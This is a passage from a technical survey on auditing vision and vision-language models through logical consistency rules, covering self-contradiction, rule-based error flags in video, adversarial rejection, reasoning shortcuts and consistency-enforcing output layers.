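- *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds that models built like LLaVA do not form a clear representation of what is in the picture until the middle or late layers. By then, the information has passed the early layers that recall facts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents the object clearly from the start, so this cannot explain its contradictions.

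Training experiments give more direct evidence. Tan and colleagues trained only the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plant questions and left the encoder unchanged. The model's HCA on plant images rose from 17.7% to 29.3%. Training on text alone raised it by 4.1 points. So the language model is part of the cause of the low scores, but the team doubted that this kind of training could solve the problem.

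Li, Zheng and Ling improved the same model much more. Their version first reasons down the taxonomy to name the species, then answers each question with that name in the prompt. After training on plants, its HCA was 63.0% on plants and 43.7% on animals, compared with 32.8% and 35.7% for the model ten times its size. The share of correctly named plants with a wrong answer at a higher level of the taxonomy fell from 58% to 15%. Without the step that names the species first, HCA on plants was 49.6%. The larger model was still better on birds, at 66.4% compared with 60.7%.

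An earlier version of their method shows the risk of judging such training on one dataset. The team trained the model to list every level before answering, which raised HCA on plants to 57.5%. But HCA on animals fell from 19.9% to 4.3%, because the model had learned to start every list with the plant kingdom. The model's list for the same image could also change with the level in the question, so it contradicted itself even when it wrote out the whole path.

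### Related questions about one image

Before today's vision-language models, researchers were already checking whether a model's answers to related questions agreed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes how GQA, a 2019 dataset, uses scene graphs to generate questions and identify which answers imply others. ConVQA, from the same year, also groups questions about the same fact. Such checks can show that two answers disagree, but not which one is wrong.

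The simplest pair is a statement and its negation. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025, since updated with newer models) measures how often a model contradicts itself by giving the same yes-or-no answer to both. Random answers would match half the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro gave matching answers in fewer than 10% of pairs, but Gemini-2.5-Pro did so in 87%, despite good overall scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 100% because it gave the same answer to every question.

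Older models often accepted false statements. In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 accepted 78% of absurd statements about where things were, and it was consistent in only 1.2% of cases when the researchers reversed a statement. CLIP was consistent in 57.1% of cases (95% interval 44% to 69%), possibly because it compares texts with an image instead of answering "yes" or "no".

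How often current models contradict themselves also depends on the kind of question. In *Seeking in Space*, proprietary and larger open-weight models almost never compared two distances in a way that contradicted their own estimates. On questions that swap the viewpoint, the proprietary models contradicted themselves in 10% to 37% of pairs when they had to explore the scene on their own. When the relevant views were supplied, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol had overall violation rates below 2.5%.

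A model can also contradict itself by consistently applying one wrong heuristic. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) describes a test that uses pairs of photographs of the same two objects, with one photograph taken closer to the first object and the other taken closer to the second. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave contradictory answers about which object was physically larger in 23 of 35 pairs. A model that always chose the object that looked larger in each photograph would contradict itself in every pair.

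### Separating contradiction from random variation

A fixed classifier gives the same output each time it receives the same image. A vision-language model may sample its words at random, so its answers can vary even when nothing in the question changes. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p each time, independently. Two answers to the same question then disagree with probability

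2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, this is 18%. If the model understands negation perfectly and is just as accurate on the negated question, its answers to the two questions will also contradict each other 18% of the time. An auditor who asked each question only once might mistake these contradictions for a failure to understand negation.

To tell the two apart, the auditor can ask each question several times, unchanged. A model that always answers "yes" gives the same answer to every repeat but contradicts that answer whenever the question is negated. Taking the majority of three answers before checking the rule reduces the 18% in the example to about 5%, but leaves the always-"yes" model at 100%. If the deployed system will use single answers, the audit should also report the rate for single answers.

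The auditor also needs to fix the wording, the options and how they were chosen, the sampling settings and the model version. Asking all the questions in one conversation lets the model match its later answers to its earlier ones, so it is a different test from asking them separately. The order of the options should vary between repeats, so that a tendency to pick option A is not mistaken for a consistent answer about birds.

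The linked questions also need checking, because two questions that are not equivalent may have different right answers. For *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), people compared every automatically generated pair of equivalent questions with its image, then corrected or removed the faulty ones.

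## Finding errors without labels, using rules across frames and objects

A rule check uses only a model's output and the rules, so it can run on unlabelled images. Wu and colleagues ran one on about 600,000 unlabelled faces. This is useful after deployment, when a model processes far more images than people can label. Kang and colleagues estimated in 2020 that Tesla's cars would capture over 100 times as many images in a day as the largest image dataset contained.

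Errors can also be sought without labels by picking out predictions with low confidence, though a missed object may leave no box and so no confidence score to examine, as *TRIM* (2026) points out in describing a monitor for detectors that use LiDAR (laser measurements of distance). In video, the object's boxes in earlier frames can reveal that it was missed.

### From detections to a flag

Naik, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *TorchQL*, describe a language for writing such checks as database queries. One of their rules is that if a model detects an object in two consecutive frames, it should also detect it in the third. The check has six steps:

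1. The model predicts boxes and labels for every frame.
2. The program groups each frame with the two that follow it.
3. It matches boxes that seem to show the same object.
4. It keeps objects that have a match in the second frame but not in the third.
5. It drops objects that were not near the centre of the first frame, since an object near the edge may simply leave the view.
6. It flags the remaining cases.

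Suppose a model outputs the boxes below, where the numbers are horizontal positions in pixels and each object's box keeps the same height.

| Frame | Person | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 to 540 | 800 to 1000 |
| 2 | 504 to 544 | 790 to 990 |
| 3 | no box | 780 to 980 |

The two person boxes share 36 of the 44 pixels they cover in total, an overlap of 82%, so the program treats them as the same person. The car's boxes overlap by 90% each time. In the third frame, no box overlaps the person's last position, so the program flags the person and not the car.

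Naik and colleagues ran the check on predictions from the model OneFormer for 15,000 frames from Cityscapes, a dataset of street videos filmed from a car. They built the rule in steps, first selecting the 4,591 frames with at least one predicted pedestrian. Comparing pedestrian counts in neighbouring frames reduced these to 3,638, and the full rule left 627, about 4% of the total, which is few enough for a person to look through.

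### How many flags were real errors

The team then applied the rule to every kind of object and found 6,264 disappearances. To test these flags, they used the 500 frames that Cityscapes labels. The rule flagged objects in 113 of them, and in 71 of those the model had missed an object that was there. The precision, or share of flags that point to a real error, was therefore 62.83%, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 71%.

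The rule's recall, the share of errors it flags, was only 5.12%. This is 71 frames divided by the 1,388 objects that the model got wrong, so the recall would be somewhat higher if some of those frames contained several flagged misses.

The 500 frames contain 1,388 errors, an average of almost three per frame, so a frame chosen at random would often contain an error too. The flag is more useful than a random choice because it also shows where to look.

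Some of the other 42 flags may also mark real errors. The model may have been wrong in the first two frames and right in the third, for example if it briefly mistook a shadow for a person. The test would count such a flag as a false alarm because it checks only whether the model missed something in the third frame. In other cases, the object may have gone behind a truck, or the program may have failed to match its boxes.

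A second rule flagged vehicles that seemed to move too fast between frames. In one case, the first box covered only part of a bicycle and the next covered all of it, so the bicycle appeared to jump. Labels were available for 36 of the flagged frames, and every flagged object in them was an error. Precision was 100% (95% interval about 90% to 100%) and recall was 2.59%.

The team set the speed limit at the 99th percentile of the measured speeds. About 1% of the measurements will exceed this limit even if the detector is perfect, so the number of flags does not measure how good the model is. To compare two models, an auditor would need to fix the limit in advance, preferably in metres per second.

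The same approach can find mistakes in labels. iWildCam is a dataset of photos from cameras triggered by passing animals, and some of its labels still name an animal after it has left the view. Because animals usually move, Naik and colleagues flagged pairs of consecutive frames that had an animal label but almost no change between them. They flagged 280 of 69,972 pairs and inspected 20 of the flagged ones. Of these, 17 contained no animal, so the precision in this small sample was 85%.

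### Model assertions

Kang and colleagues call their checks "model assertions", after the assertions that programmers write to catch bugs. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a possible error is, or zero if it finds nothing. Each assertion in the study was at most 60 lines of code.

The team tested three rules on night video from a street camera, using SSD, a detector trained on still photographs. A fourth rule compared camera and LiDAR detections in driving data. For each rule, the team inspected 50 randomly chosen flags.

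| Rule | Flags with a detector error | Flags with a detector or tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle should not vanish and return within a short time | 96% | 100% |
| A vehicle should not appear for only a short time | 88% | 100% |
| Three vehicle boxes should not overlap heavily | 100% | – |
| Camera and LiDAR detections should agree | 98% | – |

The first two rules depend on a program that tracks each vehicle from frame to frame. In two of the 50 flags for the first rule and six of the 50 for the second, the tracker made the mistake and the detector was right. An auditor judging only the detector should count these flags as false alarms, but a team that maintains the whole system may want to fix the tracker's mistakes too.

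The first rule had a precision of 96%, compared with 63% for the disappearance rule in TorchQL. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues require the vehicle to come back, which excludes many real disappearances, such as cars driving away. The two studies also used different detectors and videos, which may explain some of the gap. Waiting for the object to return delays the flag, which could be a problem for a car that has to react immediately.

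The team did not use the rules about vanishing and appearing on the driving data because it had only two frames per second. Half a second is long enough for a real car to go behind another one.

The sensor rule projects the LiDAR boxes onto the camera image and checks whether a camera box overlaps each one. A mismatch means at least one sensor's model is probably wrong, but it doesn't show which one. If both models miss the same pedestrian, the rule doesn't detect the error.

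Many of the errors that the assertions found had high confidence. Some were at the 94th percentile of confidence among all boxes, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have missed them. Vehicles that vanished had no confidence score of their own, so the team used the average score of the surrounding boxes.

The flags also helped improve the detector. When a car vanishes for one frame, a program can estimate the missing box from the boxes in neighbouring frames and use it as a training label. Kang and colleagues retrained SSD on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the first rule, and its mAP rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without human labelling. The training and test videos came from the same camera on different days, so part of the improvement may be specific to that street.

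### What determines precision and recall

A hard rule always holds in the real world, so every prediction it flags is wrong and its precision is 100%. Rules about motion are usually soft, and their precision depends on how often real motion breaks them compared with how often the model's predictions do.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a video are briefly hidden behind something else. Detector A also loses 200 vehicles that are in plain view, and detector B loses only 20.

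| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Real disappearances flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Detector errors flagged | 200 | 20 |
| Precision | 67% | 17% |

The same rule's precision falls from 67% to 17% because detector B is better. The precision that Kang and colleagues measured with SSD, already an old detector in 2020, may therefore not apply to a newer one.

Precision also depends on measuring the right quantity. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that checks whether a driving model's planned path matches its stated reasoning. Many of the monitor's false alarms came from treating the shape of the road as a manoeuvre. In one case, the stated reasoning was to move slightly to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the direction the car was facing. A path can bend to the right simply because it follows a curved lane, so this offset alone does not show a contradiction.

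Giving the monitor lane-relative positions instead of the original coordinates removed many of these false alarms. A language model judged whether the words and the path matched. Claude Opus 5.5's F1 rose from 0.61 with the original coordinates to 0.82 with lane positions. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, scored 0.71 with lane positions, which is higher than Claude's score without them, so the description of the path mattered more here than the size of the judge.

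Recall is limited because many errors break no rule. If a detector never finds a parked car, there is no box to vanish in a later frame. If a model calls a van a bus in every frame, or always labels a poster as a person, its labels are wrong but consistent. Rules across frames therefore find errors that come and go but mostly miss errors that persist.

Adding rules can raise recall, but the gain may be small. Based on the published figures, the two TorchQL rules together would find less than 8% of the errors, even if they never flagged the same error.

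### Relations between objects

Other rules concern the relations between objects in a single image. *Consistent Scene Graph Generation by Constraint Optimization* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2022) tested such rules on scene graphs for two kinds of computer-generated pictures. Blocksworld pictures show stacks of simple shapes, and CLEVR pictures show similar shapes spread out on a surface.

Some rules follow from geometry or physics. For example, nothing can rest on top of a sphere, and if A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A. The team also invented rules to imitate traffic or safety regulations, such as that no object may hold a larger one. All the test scenes satisfied the rules, so every violation in the model's output was a mistake.

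The team compared two kinds of model. One predicts the relation between each pair of objects directly, and the other predicts the objects' coordinates and works out the relations from them. In the table, relation recall is the share of true relations for which the model found the relation and identified both objects correctly. A scene counts as wrong if it contains any mistake.

| Pictures and model | Relation recall | Wrong scenes | Scenes counted as breaking a rule | Wrong scenes after correction |
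|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, relations predicted | 98.41% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 1.15% |
| The same, with a quarter of the training images | 95.95% | 25.7% | 16.85% | 4.1% |
| Blocksworld, coordinates predicted | 99.42% | 1.8% | 0% | 1.8% |
| CLEVR, relations predicted | 99.91% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the model finds over 98% of the relations but breaks a rule in 9% of scenes. By the published counts, the rules flagged 52% of its wrong scenes (9.1/17.5). This recall is far higher than in the driving study, partly because the rules cover almost everything the model outputs and a single violation is enough to flag a whole scene.

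The true share is probably higher. The last column shows the results after a solver corrected the inadmissible scene graphs, much as in the ROAD-R study. The solver changes only scenes that break a rule. In the first row, it corrected at least 16.35% of all scenes, but only 9.1% break a rule according to the published count. The count may therefore leave out some of the rules that the solver enforced. If so, the full rule set would flag at least 93% of the wrong scenes.

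The third row is very different because a program works out left and right from coordinates, so it cannot place A to the left of B and B to the left of A. The model broke none of the rules, which therefore flagged none of the 36 scenes it got wrong out of 2,000 test images (1.8%).

Chen and colleagues also tested two rules on 4,597 photographs from Visual Genome, a large collection of images with labelled relations. One rule forbids loops, such as A above B and B above A, and the other requires at least one person in every image. A recent model's scene graphs satisfied both rules 64.43% of the time. The solver raised this to 100%, while relation recall rose only from 33.04% to 33.15%.

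The second rule held only because the team had selected photographs with a person in them. On ordinary photographs, it would flag every correct description of an empty street. The first rule is more generally valid, but it still failed in about 0.15% of the labelled scenes, possibly because of labelling mistakes.

### Misread scenes and unusual scenes

A flag from a soft rule may come from a misread scene or an unusual one. For example, the earlier rule that a baby in a video should have an adult watching it may raise a flag because the model missed the adult or because the baby was alone.

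| | Model's labels satisfy the rule | Model's labels break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An adult is watching | no flag | false alarm caused by a model error |
| The baby is alone | missed event caused by a model error | correct warning |

The errors in the top right cell, which an audit of the model is meant to find, raise the same flag as the events in the bottom right cell, which a safety system for babies is meant to detect. Someone has to watch the video to tell them apart.

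Ascárate and colleagues study the second task, in which the scene itself breaks the rule. Their simplest method takes a model's score for each label, treats the labels as independent, and calculates the probability that the rule fails. They measure success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen scene that breaks the rule scores higher than one that satisfies it (0.5 for guessing).

The team compared this method with a network trained to predict from image features whether the rule is broken. The training data may contain no real violations, so they created artificial ones by combining features from different images. For example, they could combine features from a video with a baby and a video without an adult.

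| Data | Average precision of the labels | AUROC from label scores | AUROC of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, still images of shapes | – | 0.9995 | – |
| CLEVRER, videos of colliding shapes | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages, photographs | 0.596 | 0.821 | 0.899 |
| VidOR, real videos | 0.057 | 0.490 | 0.724 |

The label scores identify rule-breaking scenes almost perfectly on simple still images, but do no better than guessing on VidOR. The model recognises the labels in VidOR very poorly, so a flag based on them gives almost no information about whether a baby is alone.

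The trained network did better with features from the same model, so poor labels do not explain the whole failure. Ascárate and colleagues attribute the drop from CLEVR to CLEVRER to the assumption that labels are independent. A collision always involves two objects, for example, so labels that describe collisions tend to occur together.

### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can change an image slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) uses rule violations to reject such images. If an attacker makes the classifier label a motorbike "cat" but does not raise the score for "animal", the prediction breaks the rule that cats are animals.

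The method adds up a fuzzy penalty for each rule. For "if cat, then animal", the penalty is

cat × (1 − animal)

With scores of 0.9 for cat and 0.2 for animal, this is 0.72. The system rejects an image if the total is above a limit, which the team set so that it would also reject about 10% of normal validation images.

An attacker could satisfy the implication rules vacuously by lowering every score, so the rule sets also require at least one class. The team gave extra weight to rules that force the model to choose one.

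The rejections made the classifiers more robust on all three datasets when the attacker did not know the rules. They helped less on CIFAR-100, where most of the rules only link a class to a broader one. The altered images often raised the scores for both a wrong class and its broader class, such as "shark" and "fish", so the labels agreed with each other. In tests on animal pictures, larger rule sets worked better, and a rule set with a few false rules still helped.

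The protection was much weaker when the attacker knew the rules, because such an attacker can include the rule penalty in the attack and search for a change that produces a wrong but consistent prediction. This may require a larger change to the image, but a low violation score still does not prove that an image is genuine.

Where attacks are rare, a limit that rejects 10% of normal images would produce mostly false alarms. If one image in 1,000 is altered and the system catches it, the system will also reject about 100 normal images, so only about 1% of its rejections will be correct. The results mainly show that the scores carry some information about attacks. A practical system would need a stricter limit or a second check.

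### New weather, cameras and places

Melacci and colleagues argue that violations should become more common as images become less like the training data. Training encourages a model's predictions to satisfy the rules on the training images, but nothing ensures that they will do so on other images. If this also holds for fog or a new camera, a rising violation rate could be a sign of falling accuracy before anyone has labelled the new images.

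Their experiments do not test this, because they use changes an attacker chose to mislead the model rather than changes caused by fog. The CIFAR-100 results also show one way such a warning could fail, since a model's labels can change together and be wrong but still consistent.

A detector could break fewer rules as it gets worse. Suppose 100 cars pass a camera in clear weather and another 100 pass in fog.

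| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Cars the detector finds at least once | 95 | 30 |
| Cars that vanish and return | 10 | 6 |
| Violations per 100 cars on the road | 10 | 6 |
| Violations per 100 cars found | 11 | 20 |

The detector misses 70 cars in fog instead of 5, but the number of violations falls because it detects fewer cars that it could later lose track of. In this example, dividing the violations by the number of detected cars reveals the problem. That would not work if the detector found only the nearest cars and tracked them well, because the number of violations and the rate per detected car would both fall.

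Before relying on rule violations as a warning, an operator should label a sample of images from several conditions and check whether the violation rate rises when accuracy falls. The operator should also record the number of detections. If a camera that normally finds 95 cars an hour finds only 30 while traffic is unchanged, the drop is a warning even if the model breaks no rules.

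## Why zero violations does not mean correct predictions

A prediction can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, as in these cases.

| The image shows | The model outputs | Why the output satisfies the rules |
|---|---|---|
| a red light | traffic light, green | the light has only one colour |
| a pedestrian crossing the road | pedestrian | "if crossing, then pedestrian or cyclist" applies only when the model predicts "crossing" |
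| a red light, with scores of 0.60 for red and 0.70 for green | traffic light, green | an output layer removed "red" because it had the lower score |

The first row is an ordinary mistake. The other two matter more here because developers can cause such mistakes by trying to reduce violations.

### How training can satisfy a rule vacuously

Suppose a developer adds a penalty for breaking the rule "if A, then B", and the model gives A the score a and B the score b. As a clause, the rule is "not A, or B". In the product version of fuzzy logic, which *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* includes among its options, "x or y" is true to degree 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Substituting 1 − a for x and b for y gives

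satisfaction = 1 − a(1 − b)

The penalty is the amount by which this falls short of 1, which gives the formula that Melacci and colleagues used to reject altered images:

penalty = a(1 − b)

The developer wants the model to reach zero by raising b to 1, but it can also do so by lowering a to 0. The gradients show how quickly the penalty changes with each score:

∂penalty/∂a = 1 − b

∂penalty/∂b = −a

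At a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the penalty is 0.42 and the gradients are 0.7 for a and −0.6 for b. Lowering a by 0.01 reduces the penalty by 0.007, while raising b by 0.01 reduces it by 0.006. Training therefore lowers a and raises b, but it changes a faster.

If training adjusted the scores a and b directly in small steps, with no other influence, a would fall below 0.5 when b had reached only 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would go from predicting A without B to predicting neither, which would remove the violation.

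Lowering a has more effect whenever a + b is less than 1. The difference is greatest for a label the model has not learned. A network usually converts an unbounded number for each label into a score between 0 and 1, and a score close to 0 barely changes when that number does. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.01, the gradient on the number behind a is 40 times as large as the gradient on the number behind b.

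Labels normally counteract this. If a training image has the label A, the ordinary loss keeps *a* high, so the model has to raise *b* to satisfy the rule. Vacuous satisfaction is therefore mainly a risk on unlabelled images, where developers often hope that rules can replace labels. Wu and colleagues claim a similar effect, that rule-based training makes face classifiers "afraid" to predict attributes, though most of their results did not show it.

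### Learning the digit 6 from a rule

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training data and instead gave the model the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The figures below are for images of 6s, except for overall accuracy.

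| Training method | Overall accuracy | Rule satisfied | Upside-down 6 not labelled 9 | 6 labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| The team's method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

The semantic loss raised compliance from 27.4% to 97.0%, but the model still did not recognise a single 6. It had almost stopped labelling upside-down 6s as 9s, so the rule applied to only 3% of the 6s, and the model broke it every time. Its ordinary violation rate was therefore 3%, but its conditional violation rate, which counts only cases where the rule applies, was 100%. For the team's method, the ordinary rate was about 1% and the conditional rate about 2%.

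That method gives each alternative in a clause its own weight and adjusts the weights during training, so the model can learn which alternative should hold for each image. It worked well here, but the model read only about half of the upside-down 6s as 9s, compared with 73% for the model trained without the rule.

A rule penalty can even increase violations. On CIFAR-100, the team used the rule that the total probability of each broader class should be either 0% or 100%. One network satisfied this rule 63.0% of the time without a penalty, 31.2% with the DL2 penalty and 81.1% with the team's method.

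*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) repeated the digit test with 10,000 training examples. With the semantic loss, the model avoided the label 9 for 100% of upside-down 6s and again recognised no 6s. The conditional rate is then 0/0 and cannot reveal the problem, so an auditor would have to notice that the rule never applied.

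The method from the 2024 study also recognised no 6s in this test, compared with 97.7% in its own paper. Different training settings may explain the gap, but the result casts doubt on how reliably the method works. DeepStochLog, an existing system, recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92.3%. When they hid the labels for 9 instead, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of the 9s and their method only 65.6%.

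### Right decisions from wrong concepts

Some systems, called neuro-symbolic, use a network to detect concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and then apply fixed rules to turn them into a decision. Developers often train these systems with labels for the decisions only, because labelling every concept is expensive.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies a failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model fits the training decisions as well as possible but its concepts do not match what is in the images. In the paper's example, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the model labels pedestrians as red lights. Developers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, so the ambulance might not stop for pedestrians.

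| The scene contains | Concept predicted | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red light | red light | stops | drives on |
| a pedestrian | red light | stops | drives on |
| neither | none | drives on | drives on |

Neither the car nor the ambulance breaks a rule. The car makes the right decision in every row, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian.

We can count how many such mistakes the car's rule allows. A scene may contain a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. The car may drive on only if there is neither, so the model has to get that scene right. The other three scenes all require the car to stop, so the model can confuse them with one another and still make the right decision. Each can be assigned any of the three "stop" concept sets, which gives 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 possible assignments, only one of them correct. Collecting more images of these scenes would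 not help, because all 27 lead to the right decision in every scene.

The same kind of count works for other rule sets. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether the rules allow exactly one assignment of concepts or several. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that counts the shortcuts before training.

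The network's design can reduce the number of possible assignments. In the car example, only the correct one remains if the "red light" output depends only on whether there is a red light, and the "pedestrian" output only on whether there is a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues found a similar effect in models that added two handwritten digits. Between 83% and 100% of the models took a shortcut when they processed the digits together, and none did when they processed each digit separately. Two digits are easy to separate, but lights and people in a street photograph are harder to separate because they appear in the same image.

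Gaps in the training data can bring shortcuts back. If every pedestrian in the training images appears with a red light, a model that never detects pedestrians will still make every training decision correctly.

Ruling out every wrong reading of the digits does not guarantee that training finds the right one. Takemura and Inoue trained models on four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model could get all four right by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only the correct reading. This addition raised the digit accuracy of a system called NeurASP from 41.1% to 97.4%, but accuracy with the semantic loss stayed at 19.1%.

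### Tests on driving images

Marconato and colleagues also tested for shortcuts on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes. The model must predict which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Each scene has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear. The rules link concepts to actions and exclude contradictions, such as stopping while moving forward.

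The team used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the output follows the rules. Every version in the table therefore has a violation rate of zero under these rules.

| DeepProbLog training | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Action labels, with a term that encourages varied concepts | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Action and concept labels, with the same term | 68.3% | 61.7% |
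| Concepts learned first from labels, then fixed | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Adding concept labels raised concept F1 by 21 points but lowered action F1 by 3 points. A developer who looked only at violations and action F1 would choose the version in the second row, even though it predicts concepts much less accurately than the versions trained with concept labels.

Shortcuts do not explain all the concept errors. Even with concept labels, F1 reached only about 62%, and many images lacked the correct labels for concepts needed to predict left turns. The 21-point difference is better evidence of a shortcut than the low 39.4% score. For some actions, the model trained only on action labels also gave the same set of concepts to every scene.

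The gap can be much larger in artificial tests. When the team trained models to add digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, those trained with the semantic loss reached an F1 of 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits.

A few concept labels can help a lot on such tasks. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave DeepProbLog one labelled image of each digit and compared new images with these examples. Concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on a similar addition task and from 25% to 94% on pictures of coloured shapes. They also report an improvement on BDD-OIA.

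*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) likewise used one labelled example per concept. Its method reached 96% digit accuracy on the addition task, compared with 27% for an earlier method without such examples. They did not test it on driving images. Their main sign of a shortcut is the gap between label accuracy and concept accuracy. An auditor can make this comparison too, but needs a test set with labelled concepts.

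### Output layers that guarantee consistency

DeepProbLog is one of several systems whose outputs cannot violate their rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues' survey describes others that enforce class hierarchies. One predicts only the most specific classes and looks up the broader ones, as Park and colleagues did with BioCLIP.

Another layer, from *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, replaces each class's score with the highest score among that class and its subclasses. In the earlier example, where "sparrow" scores 0.70 and "bird" scores 0.60, the layer raises "bird" to 0.70, which prevents a violation at any threshold.

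A layer could also enforce the rule by lowering "sparrow" to 0.60. At a threshold of 0.65, raising "bird" gives the photograph both labels, while lowering "sparrow" gives it neither. The first result is correct if the photograph shows a sparrow, and the second is correct if it shows a bat. Both methods guarantee zero violations but not correct labels.

For exclusion rules, a layer can give every forbidden combination zero probability and choose the most likely remaining combination. Suppose a model gives a red light scores of 0.60 for red and 0.70 for green, and we treat the scores as independent probabilities.

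| Colours | Probability before the rule | Probability after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| red and green | 0.42 | 0 |
| green only | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| red only | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| neither | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The layer outputs "green" and deletes the correct label. Before the layer applied the rule, the most likely combination of labels was impossible, which was a strong sign of an error, but the final output no longer shows this.

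### What to measure after enforcement

The violation rate of the final output is zero by design, so it provides no information about the model. An auditor can still save the scores from before the correction and measure:

- how many predictions would have broken a rule at the threshold the system uses
- how many labels the layer added or removed, counted separately for each rule
- how many of those changes were right, using a labelled sample

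Each change to a yes-or-no label either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose a model labels 1,000 traffic lights, each either red or green. It gives 100 of them both colours, and the layer removes the colour with the lower score. The layer removes the wrong colour from 70 of these lights and the correct colour from the other 30, leaving only the wrong one.

| | Before correction | After correction |
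|---|---|---|
| Correct colour only | 860 | 930 |
| Wrong colour only | 40 | 70 |
| Both colours | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong label decisions, out of 2,000 | 180 | 140 |
| Violation rate | 10% | 0% |

The correction improves overall accuracy, but the number of lights labelled with only the wrong colour rises from 40 to 70. If the layer had removed the correct colour from 50 of the 100 lights, the violation rate would still have fallen to zero, but the number of wrong label decisions would have stayed at 180.

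If the developer trained the network together with the layer, many of the violations counted before the correction may not indicate mistakes. The network may learn to give "bird" a low score because the layer will raise it whenever "sparrow" scores highly. The auditor should therefore not compare these counts with those of an ordinary classifier.

Some systems, such as those that look up the broader classes, have no uncorrected output to examine, so the auditor has to check their predictions against labels. For a neuro-symbolic system, this means checking the concepts as well as the final decision.

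### Whether to enforce the rules

The main reason to enforce hard rules is that other software may depend on them. A route planner may have instructions for a red light and for a green light, but none for a light labeled both red and green. Enforcement prevents the planner from ever receiving that input, and the corrections on ROAD-R showed that this can be done without reducing measured accuracy.

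This argument does not extend to soft rules, because a layer that enforced one would change correct labels whenever a real exception occurred.

Even with hard rules, enforcement can make a system less safe if it hides errors that another part of the system could have handled. A car that receives "red and green" for a traffic light can slow down or wait for the next frame. If enforcement removes "red", the car has no signal to do either, and a person reviewing the output would also see nothing unusual.

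Shortcuts pose a similar problem because the mistaken concepts may cause no visible error until someone reuses them, as *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes giving lower confidence to the affected concepts. A model that cannot reliably tell pedestrians from red lights could then still stop the car, while its low confidence in both concepts would signal that other software should not rely on either.

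A system that corrects contradictions can also keep the warning by marking each prediction it changed. In the traffic light example, 30% of the corrected lights have the wrong colour, compared with 4% of the others. The planner would receive a single colour for each light, but it could treat the 100 marked lights with more caution.
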